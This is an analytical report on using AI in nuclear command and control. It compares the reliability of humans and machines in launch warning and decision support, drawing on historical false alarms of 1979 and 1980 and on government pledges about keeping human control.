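# Human and machine reliability in AI-assisted nuclear decisions

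## The dispute and the chain of nuclear decisions

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, computers, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version consists of some 250 ground, space and airborne systems. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising it to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Much of the equipment dates from the Cold War, and replacing it has raised the question of how much artificial intelligence (AI) the new equipment should contain. Writers on the subject tend to accuse each other of misplaced trust, either in human judgment or in machines.

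This report uses two possible roles for AI as examples. One is an AI that classifies a satellite alert as a missile launch or something harmless. The other is a large language model, the kind of text-generating software behind ChatGPT, that summarises a crisis and lists options for a leader's advisers.

Any such use must meet a requirement that the US military calls "always/never". As Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and must never launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without such an order. These requirements conflict, because anything that makes a launch faster and more certain in a real attack also leaves less opportunity to discover that an apparent attack is false.

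### From a missile launch to a launch order

Early warning means the satellites, radars and staff that detect missile launches and judge whether an attack is under way. The steps that follow a detection are partly secret, but *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the American sequence minute by minute for a Russian intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) attack. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying the system.

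| Minutes after launch | What people do | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Infrared satellites detect the rocket's hot exhaust and send the data to several warning centres at once |
| 1–4 | Warning teams at NORAD (the US-Canadian aerospace defence command) and US Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Computers process the satellite data |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial advisers into an emergency conference | Voice and video links connect them |
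| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one | |
| 10–15 | Warning teams confirm the attack | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon war room formats and sends it | Communication links carry the order to submarines, bombers and silos |
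| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order, set the targets and unlock the missiles | |
| 22–27 | | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

The alert classifier from the first example would be used at the stage in the second row, where people now have three minutes. Welna (2017), a radio report, gave the same figure for the team in Colorado, but Blair was the expert in that report too, so it is not independent confirmation.

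An alert must pass several checks before it reaches a president. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) describe them in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. Human analysts interpret the data and consider the international situation, because a lone alert on a quiet day deserves more suspicion than one during a war. Two sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, must also both register the event, a test called dual phenomenology. A conference then pools any other available information.

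Dual phenomenology is valuable because satellites and radars fail for different reasons. Solar glare, for example, can confuse an infrared sensor but produces no radar echo. A single AI that merged the satellite and radar data could introduce what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one fault or deception makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. Timing also limits dual phenomenology. In Blair's timetable, the radars pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, after the first briefing, so a president might begin to weigh a nuclear response based on satellite data alone.

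At the top of the chain, the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's companion brief on launch authority. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise the president. According to Blair, senior advisers have sometimes failed to join the conference in time, both in exercises and in real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The language model in the second example belongs to this stage of the chain. It is a form of decision support, which is software that assesses, summarises or recommends while a person decides.

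People can also make mistakes after the decision. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

These timings all describe the American system. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, stress that arrangements vary widely between countries. Russia's system resembles the American one in scale and age, while China's is simpler and has less old hardware to work around. India and Pakistan each put nuclear weapons under a collective body and keep their command hubs near the political centre, which raises the concern that a single strike could disable them. An error rate measured in one country's system therefore cannot be assumed to apply to another's.

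### Launch under attack

The time pressure in the table comes from one option, launch under attack, which means firing nuclear weapons after warning of incoming missiles but before they land. It matters mainly for ICBMs, because they sit in fixed silos. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and wait.

Missiles from Russia need around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast might need half that. Estimates of how much of this time the president would have to decide vary. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who estimate less than 10 minutes, Blair's table gives seven, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives "at best 2-3 minutes". All three figures are calculations, because no president has gone through the sequence under a real attack. They presumably differ in how long they allow for assessing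 the alert and for launching the missiles. There is some agreement on the launch time. A 1975 RAND report, listed among the National Security Archive's declassified documents (2019), estimated that Minuteman ICBMs would be at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision, and in Blair's table the first ones leave about five minutes after it.

A submarine attack leaves less time for deliberation. Ten minutes pass before the first briefing ends, and another five pass between the order and the first launch. If the missiles' flight takes 15 minutes, no time is left to deliberate unless the staff shorten the earlier stages.

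This option is also why a false alarm, a report of an attack that is not happening, is so dangerous. People can tell that an alarm was false after half an hour, when no warheads have arrived, so it can start a war only if somebody acts on it before then.

Specialists disagree about how likely that is. Chambers and colleagues consider a massive American launch against no threat at all extremely unlikely. They report that staff identified every past false missile warning as false before it reached the point of a presidential decision, and that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. They add that a president can always wait. In their account, assessment and planning alternate rather than proceeding in one direction from alert to order. They think time pressure would most likely follow an enemy's use of nuclear weapons in a regional war, when a president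 might have hours or days. Blair was much less reassured. He told Welna that the designers had built the system for speed, in order "to bypass checks and balances".

The disagreement affects which of the two examples deserves most of the scrutiny. It is the alert classifier if the main danger lies in the half-hour sequence, and the language model if the main danger lies in a confused regional war that lasts for days, because advisers would then have time to read the model's output and ask it for more.

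### What machines already do

Computers were part of this chain long before modern AI. In the late 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, linked early warning to the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. The Air Force completed its first missile-warning radars in 1961 and launched infrared warning satellites in the 1970s, as Cortino and Murphy recount. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI together as having been integral to nuclear operations "for decades".

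Most of that automation is of an older kind. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) lists warning systems that alert operators to possible missiles, software that retargets missiles rapidly, and rockets that can broadcast launch codes to the silos. Such systems mostly follow handwritten if-then rules, and they tend to work well in predictable settings and badly in new ones. Machine learning, which underlies both examples here, instead extracts statistical patterns from large datasets, so nobody has written the rules that the finished system follows.

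People can still reject a machine's warning, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he reported a satellite alarm as a malfunction. A "human in the loop" rule requires a person to approve an action before it is carried out. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Requiring human approval establishes who decides, but it doesn't ensure that the person receives good information or uses it well.

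### The charge of misplaced trust

Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt of Erasmus University Rotterdam criticise both sides of the dispute in *Will humans and/or machines save us from nuclear doomsday?* (Clingendael Spectator, 2021). They write that proponents of AI who want a "dead hand", a system that would retaliate without a human decision, "might be guilty of having blind faith in AI", and that "sceptics do the same with human judgment".

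Onderco and Zutt give two grounds for the second half. First, the top-level policymakers they interviewed expected that people would always make the launch decision, which they take as a sign that we value human judgment uncritically. Second, they cite behavioural research showing that people are not always risk-averse and that some will gamble to avoid a bad outcome. A case for human control that assumes every leader will do anything to escape a nuclear crisis therefore rests on a false premise.

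The first ground is weak. Someone can think people are unreliable and still want a person to decide, because only a person can answer for the decision. The second ground is sound as psychology, but Onderco and Zutt attribute the opposing view only to "some scholars". The second ground also concerns only one step in the chain, since a leader's appetite for risk has little to do with how often a warning team mistakes glare for a rocket.

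Their charge also fits some texts much better than others. It fits the position they sketch themselves, on which AI should stay out of every part of NC3 because people have values, experience and reason. It fits Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, badly. Peter Rautenbach begins from human failings. Bias, anger, fear and prejudice distort judgment in a crisis, he writes, and AI could mitigate them and get through far more intelligence than an analyst can. His worry is what comes with it:

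- Machine-learning systems are brittle. A small change in the input, of a kind absent from the training data, can ruin their performance. One or two random pixels were enough to make an AI that regularly beat Atari games fall apart.
- The training data would be partly artificial. There are good records of older missiles in flight, but newer ones may need simulation, and nobody has records of a real nuclear missile attack.
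- A system can absorb the prejudices of the people who train it, and might then give routine activity by an adversary too much weight and warn of an attack.

In each case, the machine keeps running and gives people who expect it to work a wrong answer that looks right. Rautenbach proposes giving leaders more time to question the AI's output, either by giving up launching on warning or by taking silo-based missiles off high alert.

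His pixel example comes from a 2019 article and does not measure current systems. It shows that this type of failure exists, but not how often it would occur in missile warning. The point about data applies better to current systems, because even a more capable model has no real attacks to learn from or be tested against.

John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, is another critic who accepts that people are unreliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), he writes that humans "are and will forever remain highly fallible" and expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work. He would still leave the launch decision to humans, partly because he regards it as a human responsibility and partly because he thinks machines cannot replicate common sense, causal reasoning or moral judgment. Tests could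 count against the second reason, which is largely a claim about performance, but no test result would undermine the first.

Horowitz and colleagues treat misplaced trust as a fault that can mean trusting a machine too much or too little, even within the same organisation. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known. Algorithm aversion, which they discuss as a "trust gap", means rejecting the advice when it is right. With these definitions, researchers can count both errors by giving operators a mixture of correct and incorrect advice and recording which they follow.

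### Better than people, or perfect?

Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist and business professor, and Adam Waytz, a professor of management, argue in *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans* (2023) that people discussing the risks of AI should ask whether it is better than humans at a task, instead of asking, as they usually do, whether it is perfect.

They have a point. Shanahan takes the position they object to when he writes that in nuclear operations "the standard for accuracy and reliability is absolute". No warning system has met that standard. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command manual that the military has released in redacted form. The manual treats the rate of mistaken reports as something that operators can adjust but never reduce to zero. Demanding perfection only from the AI would hold it to a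 standard that the present arrangement does not meet.

Cerf and Waytz also claim that their own exploration of AI in critical decisions showed "AI's superiority to human decisions in nearly all scenarios". They give no data and cite no study to support this, and they do not say how many scenarios they used, which AI they tested, who the human participants were or what counted as a better decision. Earlier in the same paragraph, they cite a newspaper article on senior leaders who leaned towards catastrophic attacks in war games, but it covers only human decisions. The claim may come from Cerf's research at the time on a "digital twin", a decision tool that imitates a particular leader's reasoning under calmer conditions.

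The only detail they add is that, in most cases, the AI made the choice that people rejected at first but accepted after more careful thought. If people's later judgment is the standard of correctness, then people also reached the correct choice when given more time. That result would support Rautenbach's longer decision time about as well as it supports AI.

Some of their other comparisons mix up shares and rates. They argue that humans are more likely than machines to start a nuclear war, but only humans now have the authority to start one. They also report that human error causes 98 percent of road accidents. Since people drive nearly all the cars, that figure is little evidence of whether a machine would crash less often per mile.

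Another problem with "better than humans" as a yardstick is that an AI would join a system that already consists of people, rule-based software, two kinds of sensor and a conference. A proposal should be compared with that whole system. An AI could read satellite images better than a lone analyst and still make the whole chain worse, for instance if the analyst came to rely on it and stopped checking the images.

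### What reliability means

Reliability, for a person, a machine or the two together, will mean a pair of error rates under stated conditions:

- **False-alarm rate:** of the occasions when there was no attack, the share on which the system reported one.
- **Missed-attack rate:** of the occasions when there was an attack, the share on which the system did not report it or the people responsible did not believe it.

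Chambers and colleagues recognise the same two dangers further up the chain. A president might order strikes on a false warning or fail to act in time when acting would have helped.

A single accuracy figure hides the difference between false alarms and missed attacks. A warning system that reported "no attack" every day, whatever its sensors picked up, would so far have been right every day about nuclear missile attacks on the United States. It would have raised no false alarms, but its missed-attack rate would be 100 percent because it would miss any attack that occurred. Its accuracy would be high because such attacks have a very low base rate, which is how often an event occurs before any particular evidence is considered.

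Lowering one of the two rates usually raises the other, and commanders already choose the balance. According to Hayes, the 2011 manual requires "unambiguous" warning of attacks on North America, but for short-range missiles aimed at forces in a region, it puts speed first and accepts more false reports. Those troops need the extra seconds, and taking cover unnecessarily does them little harm. The same satellite data can therefore yield different error rates depending on its intended use. An AI developer cannot show that a system is reliable without reporting both rates and the threshold that produced them.

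An error rate measured on clear data in peacetime may not hold for a new type of missile, for sensors that an enemy has damaged, or for a team that has three minutes and believes a war has begun. No one can directly measure the missed-attack rate for a real nuclear strike, because none has occurred since missile warning began. Analysts have to estimate it from test launches, simulations and exercises.

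The warning teams Blair describes report no, medium or high confidence, and only medium or high confidence starts the emergency conference. These reports should be checked separately for calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the reports are right. If "high" is correct nine times in ten when a person reports it but six times in ten when a machine does, a president who hears "high" needs to know whether a person or a machine reported it.

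The language model can make the same two errors in a different form. Its summary can present a threat that the evidence does not support, or omit or play down one that the evidence does support. A human staff officer who writes the summary makes both mistakes too, and comparing the officer's error rates with the model's would require testing both on the same material with the same deadline.

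## Specifying the task and what AI would replace

An officer and a model can be compared only on a specific task, and "AI in nuclear command" is too broad to be one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025), who studies security and technology at Stanford University, points out that machine learning is one more way of programming a computer. AI could therefore in principle go anywhere that nuclear forces use computers, which is nearly everywhere. Lin describes a range of uses that runs from a word processor completing a staff member's sentence, which nobody objects to, to the decision to launch, for which he considers the use of AI absurd. Most serious proposals fall somewhere in between, and a single verdict on all of them would be wrong about many.

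### Functions and degrees of machine involvement

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, lists five functions of NC3 in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025): monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, managing the forces and directing them. These are too broad for testing. Monitoring alone includes both spotting a rocket and judging what an enemy intends. Splitting the work into jobs that someone could test separately gives a different list:

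| Function | The job | Who or what does it now in the United States | A possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a sensor has picked up a missile | Satellites, radars, rule-based software, warning teams | Classify an alert as a launch or something harmless |
| Attack assessment | Decide whether the launches are an attack, by whom and on what | Warning teams and the emergency conference | Combine sensor data with intelligence reports |
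| Option-writing | Prepare responses for the leader to choose from | War planners in advance, Strategic Command and advisers in a crisis | Summarise the crisis and list options |
| Authorisation | Decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and which | The president | Choose a response |
| Transmission | Send the order and prove that it is genuine | War room staff, communication links, launch crews | Verify identities and signals |
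| Support work | Keep weapons, people and networks fit for use | Maintenance crews, trainers, security staff | Predict which parts will fail, detect intruders in a network |

Much of the support work carries little risk. For example, if software that predicts when parts will wear out makes a mistake, a crew may replace a part too early. Cybersecurity needs more care, because a program that cuts off a suspicious connection could block a genuine launch order, violating the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

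Within each function, a machine can do more or less of the work:

1. It sorts or filters data, and a person interprets what remains.
2. It gives a judgment, such as a label or a probability, and a person decides what to report.
3. It recommends an action, and a person approves or rejects it.
4. It acts unless a person stops it in time.
5. It acts alone.

The degree of involvement is a poor guide to risk unless one also knows the function. Software that only filters satellite alerts is at the first degree, but it could do far more harm than software at the fifth degree that orders spare parts by itself. If the filter removes every alert it rates as harmless from the screen, nobody will look at those alerts again, so its rating is in effect the final decision that none of them is a missile.

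### How far AI has entered

In February 2025, the Federation held a workshop in Washington for 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and foundations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, partnered with the Federation and paid for the workshop. Participants broadly agreed that AI was already part of American NC3, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

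According to the Federation of American Scientists, the AI involved is largely "classic AI", the older rule-based kind, which for instance merges warning data from several command centres. The Federation thought that the United States was probably also exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which includes large language models. Participants with government experience said that much of the existing equipment was too old to run modern AI.

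Lin is even more cautious, writing that the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any given purpose in nuclear command. Both accounts date from 2025. AI models have become much more capable since then, but the equipment changes slowly, and outsiders cannot see what has happened inside classified programmes.

### Ideal officers and ideal machines

Besides the function and the degree of involvement, an assessment needs a comparator, the existing human or human-machine arrangement against which a proposed AI use is measured. Assessors can easily choose an unfair comparator.

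One mistake is to compare a real machine with an ideal officer. Lin comes close to this when discussing a false alarm of November 1979, which began when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. Lin argues that an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Only someone who could look beyond the data would have recognised the false alarm.

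This is a fair warning about AI, but the comparison is incomplete because the AI has only one stream of data, while the people can also check by telephone. An officer with only the same data would have had no better grounds for doubt, and an AI that also received each satellite's signal directly might have found that the signals disagreed with the tape. Whether the AI fails depends on its inputs, so a proposal has to list them.

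Lin also argues that nuclear decisions need human wisdom, compassion and mercy, but only some leaders have these qualities. An argument for human control should be based on how the leaders a country is likely to get would decide under the conditions they would face.

The opposite mistake is to compare a real officer with an ideal machine. An analyst at the end of a night shift will compare badly with an AI's score on clean, well-labelled test images, but the AI would not have such clean images in real use. Proposals to give leaders more time by speeding up the analysis can contain the same mistake, because they assume that leaders will use the extra minutes to think. Participants in the Federation's workshop worried that fast analysis would instead encourage leaders to decide sooner, and so speed up the conflict.

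Even a fair comparison with the present arrangement may not be enough. The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking whether a change of doctrine, a reorganisation or a simpler technical upgrade could bring similar benefits at less risk. Rautenbach's proposal to take silo-based missiles off high alert is one such alternative. If an AI system is meant to give a president five more minutes, the alternatives include any other way of gaining that time.

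### The two examples in full

Neither of these specifications describes a known programme. They fill in what a proposal would have to state before anyone could test it.

| | Alert classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Detection | Attack assessment (the summary) and option-writing (the list) |
| Inputs | Infrared satellite data on one alert: position, brightness over time and movement. Also cloud cover, the angle of the sun and a list of announced launches | Intelligence reports, diplomatic messages, the status of forces on both sides and existing war plans |
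| Output | A probability that the alert is a missile launch, shown beside the original data | A two-page summary with a reference for each claim, and an unranked list of options with arguments for and against each |
| User | The warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command | The leader's advisers |
| Time allowed | Ten seconds for the AI, within the teams' three minutes | One hour, including the advisers' checks |
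| Comparator | The same teams with their present software, the same data and the same deadline | Staff officers who write the same brief from the same material in the same hour |
| Error towards a false alarm | Rates a harmless source of heat as a launch | Presents a threat that the reports do not support |
| Error towards a missed attack | Rates a launch as harmless | Omits or plays down a threat that the reports do support |
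| Other errors | Gives probabilities that do not match how often it is right | Lists an option that the forces cannot carry out, or leaves out a workable one, such as waiting |
| Degree of involvement | Second: it judges, and people report | Second for the summary, and close to the third for the options |

The classifier receives no radar data, so that the radars remain an independent check. It judges only whether something is a missile launch, not whether it is an attack. If it correctly identified a test launch, the team could still mistakenly report an attack, so anyone counting errors would have to count the classifier's and the team's separately.

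Somebody must set a threshold probability, such as 80 percent, above which the classifier applies the label "launch." The developer should report results at several thresholds so that commanders can choose the balance between false alarms and missed attacks.

The language model's list is unranked so that it doesn't recommend an option, but this only partly works. Advisers may still take the first option more seriously than the fourth, or prefer the one with the most fluent argument. Participants in the Federation's workshop wanted more psychological research on how people react to the framing and pattern of options, with and without AI. The list also affects what the advisers discuss, because if the model leaves out waiting, they will consider it only if someone in the room thinks of it.

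With an hour allowed, this use suits a regional war or a slowly building crisis. A version for a missile attack, which unfolds over half an hour, would need a different specification, with perhaps a minute for checking. Good results from the one-hour version would be little evidence of how well the shorter version would work.

### What governments have ruled out

The governments that have made pledges agree that a machine should not make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their texts differ in how much else they cover. Lin quotes the American, British and French pledges of 2022. The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), includes the affirmation that presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, sets out American law on the subject.

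| Text | What should remain human | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Control as a whole, with no functions named |
| Working paper by France, Britain and the United States, July 2022 | "human control and involvement" in critical actions | Informing and executing decisions |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all critical actions | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
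| US-Chinese affirmation, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out a decision, and checking that orders are genuine |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" | NC3 systems as a whole |

The word "informing" matters most for the two examples. The posture review requires a person in the loop for actions critical to informing the president, and a launch alert seems to be one. But Lin finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warning data or recommending targets. The US-Chinese affirmation does not cover either example, since both machines operate before anyone decides.

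Even the wider wording leaves a large gap. Lin imagines a chain in which AI does everything from processing the satellite data to giving the national leader a high-confidence recommendation, and the leader then decides. This technically keeps a human in the loop, but the leader knows only what the machine has supplied, and automation bias makes the leader even less likely to question it. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because, even without an exact definition, they make people ask what the human is there to do. For the alert classifier, meaningful control might require that the team can see the original data and has time to disagree.

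Section 1638 has the force of law, but it consists of an opinion and a policy statement. The opinion, a "sense of Congress", is that AI offers opportunities to "strengthen the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks" and to make planning more efficient. The policy is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the positive human actions in the table. The section sets no test that an AI system must pass, and its policy statement does not mention the information a president receives before deciding.

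Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the section as allowing AI in early warning. Encode, a campaign group, helped to develop the provision, so its reading deserves some weight. But improving the *security* of a warning network could mean only protecting it from hackers, which is different from classifying alerts. The section does not forbid the alert classifier, but it is doubtful that Congress specifically endorsed one.

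The UN resolution is the broadest text and the one with the least support from the states it concerns. It demands human control over NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice. Its preamble also expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", which is close to the problem of what information the human sees. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states. The UN voting record shows 118 states in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining. Six of the nine that voted against have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained, so China did not support it either.

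America, Britain and France thus voted against a demand that resembles their own pledges. They may still stand by those pledges, because the resolution covers whole systems, and a government could accept human control over launch decisions without wanting the UN to oversee its radar software. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* offers only indirect support for this reading. It reports that the US delegation warned against "creating a global governance regime" when speaking about a companion resolution on military AI in general.

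Diplomacy had added little by late 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI and nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the parties' conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB.

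The pledges do not cover every nuclear power. The Federation of American Scientists counts pledges from four of the five major ones. Lin names the United States, Britain, France and China, and cites no pledge from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

### How the risk can rise without delegation

Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch, and calls the idea of giving the launch codes to ChatGPT "a misleading caricature". That may be slightly too strong, because a background paper for the Federation's workshop says that some analysts are pushing for delegation to automated systems, and cites a 2024 article whose title calls for an American "dead hand". But Lin's claim does fit what governments say they want in their pledges.

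AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even if people keep every launch decision. A machine can give leaders false confidence in a warning, as the 1979 tape illustrates. In another of Lin's scenarios, a country uses AI and better sensors to find an enemy's submarines. Submarines deter attack because they can survive one and retaliate, so a country that can find them may be more tempted to strike first. Lin also imagines an AI that is not part of any country's NC3 but has permission to attack satellites in a conventional war. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear one.

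Workshop participants added a risk that depends only on what a government believes about its rival's systems. A government that cannot inspect those systems may assume the worst, for example that the rival has connected its warning sensors directly to its missiles.

The alert classifier's error rates would measure only the first of these dangers. Even a classifier that performed very well in tests could alarm an adversary who had heard only that America was putting AI into early warning.

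### Lin's principles, and the missing metrics

Lin concludes that policymakers should examine particular AI systems in particular nuclear uses, and offers five principles for doing so:

1. People remain the most important element of nuclear command, and commitments should describe what they are to do.
2. The risk of AI depends on a country's whole nuclear posture. A false alarm is less dangerous to a country that has no vulnerable silo-based missiles to launch in a hurry.
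3. Countries should not rely on international agreements to limit AI. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code that runs on it, and a government could disguise the code.
4. Each country can reduce the risks from its own use of AI by choosing its applications carefully.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for instance by flagging worrying changes in the records of people with access to nuclear weapons so that a person can review them.

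For the fourth principle, Lin gives six conditions that make a use less risky: mistakes have minor consequences, companies are already pursuing something similar, people have time to review the output, they can check it against a known truth, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and safeguards exist against the worst failures.

The alert classifier does badly on the first and third of these, because a mistake could be catastrophic and the team has three minutes. It does better on checking, but only for test launches and harmless sources of heat, not for real attacks. The team could work without the classifier if analysts stay in practice. The radars are also a safeguard, although they report several minutes later.

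The language model's two tasks, summarising reports and listing options, should be judged separately, because a government could reasonably accept the summary and refuse the list. Companies already use such models to summarise documents, and an adviser with an hour can follow the references and compare the summary with the original reports. The list of options cannot be checked this way, because nobody can establish afterwards what would have happened under the options that a leader rejected. Lin considers recommending courses of action a poor use of AI for much the same reason.

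Lin suggests that a use of AI is likely to make more sense the more of the conditions it meets, but warns that they do not share a common scale. The six conditions are a sensible first filter, but none concerns how well people do the job now. A system could meet most of them and be worse than the staff it assists, or meet few and still improve on a poor existing arrangement.

The workshop revealed the same gap on the government's side. The participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to put more AI into NC3, or for comparing them with changes that involve no AI. This is meaningful evidence because the participants included people from the executive and legislative branches, but it comes from an unclassified meeting of 30 people, and a classified procedure could exist. The Federation of American Scientists makes a stronger claim elsewhere in its report, that no government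 guidance existed "to manage or constrain" future integration, but Section 1638, which the same report quotes, had been law for two months when the workshop met. Section 1638 sets a policy but provides no way to measure whether an AI system complies with it.

In a rough ranking, the participants rated maintenance as low-risk and planning, targeting and decision support as riskier. They generally thought AI most useful where the stakes are low, the measures of success are clear, real data exist and people can oversee the result. They counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, but they had in mind rule-based software that merges data streams. The alert classifier is also an early-warning use, yet by their criteria it would be high-risk because the stakes are very high, no data from real nuclear attacks exist and people would have three minutes for oversight.

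## Measuring the people who handle warnings

An assessor would compare the alert classifier with today's warning teams, and so would want to know how often those teams raise false alarms and how often they would miss an attack. No government publishes either figure. The public evidence is mostly histories of past false alarms, four of which come up often in arguments about human judgment.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

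On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command centre in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The attack was part of a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), by a White House military aide, passed on the fullest account from the time, which Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter.

According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a real one. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, were better able to judge the warning because they received some sensor data directly. Within a minute, they had noticed evidence that did not fit a real attack. The NORAD display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the radars that should have tracked them were working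 normally and had detected none. The warning satellites had seen no launches either. Officers discussed the evidence in a threat assessment conference, an emergency call one level below the one that includes the president, and concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD's assessment took eight minutes. Both figures exceed the three minutes Blair's timetable gives warning teams, although the officers had good reasons for doubt well within that time.

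Sources disagree about how far the military reacted. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, which may be a confusion with June 1980, when bomber crews did so. Brown had access to the military's records, but he also had a reason to sound reassuring. Diplomats were more reassuring still, telling NATO allies in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) that the data was "almost immediately recognized as spurious", which differs from what Brown had written about NORAD's own staff.

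According to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on Brown's account that he should have heard about the mistake immediately. Aaron, a White House official, called the account an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said nobody could work out from it what had happened.

It is unclear whether the cause should count as a human error. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing software on its own computers when the simulated attack "inexplicably" moved to the live display. The Archive calls the usual story, that someone loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

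### A faulty chip, June 1980

The next serious alarm, in June 1980, had a clearer cause, a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent a filler message to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. Hart and Goldwater investigated the incident for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The table combines their account with the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter.

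| Minutes after the first false display, 3 June | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display shows two missiles from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. SAC telephones NORAD, whose staff see no launches |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their planes to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles. The duty officer calls a conference |
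| Soon after | The Pentagon's display shows 220 ICBMs that have supposedly already landed. The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the data as false within minutes because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts. NORAD's own screens never showed the false data, because they received their information by another route.

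The response to the incident continued long after people had judged the evidence correctly. The Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. But under standard procedure, calling one also set off preparations to launch the Pacific Command's airborne command post. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat and, according to the National Security Archive, stayed up for several hours.

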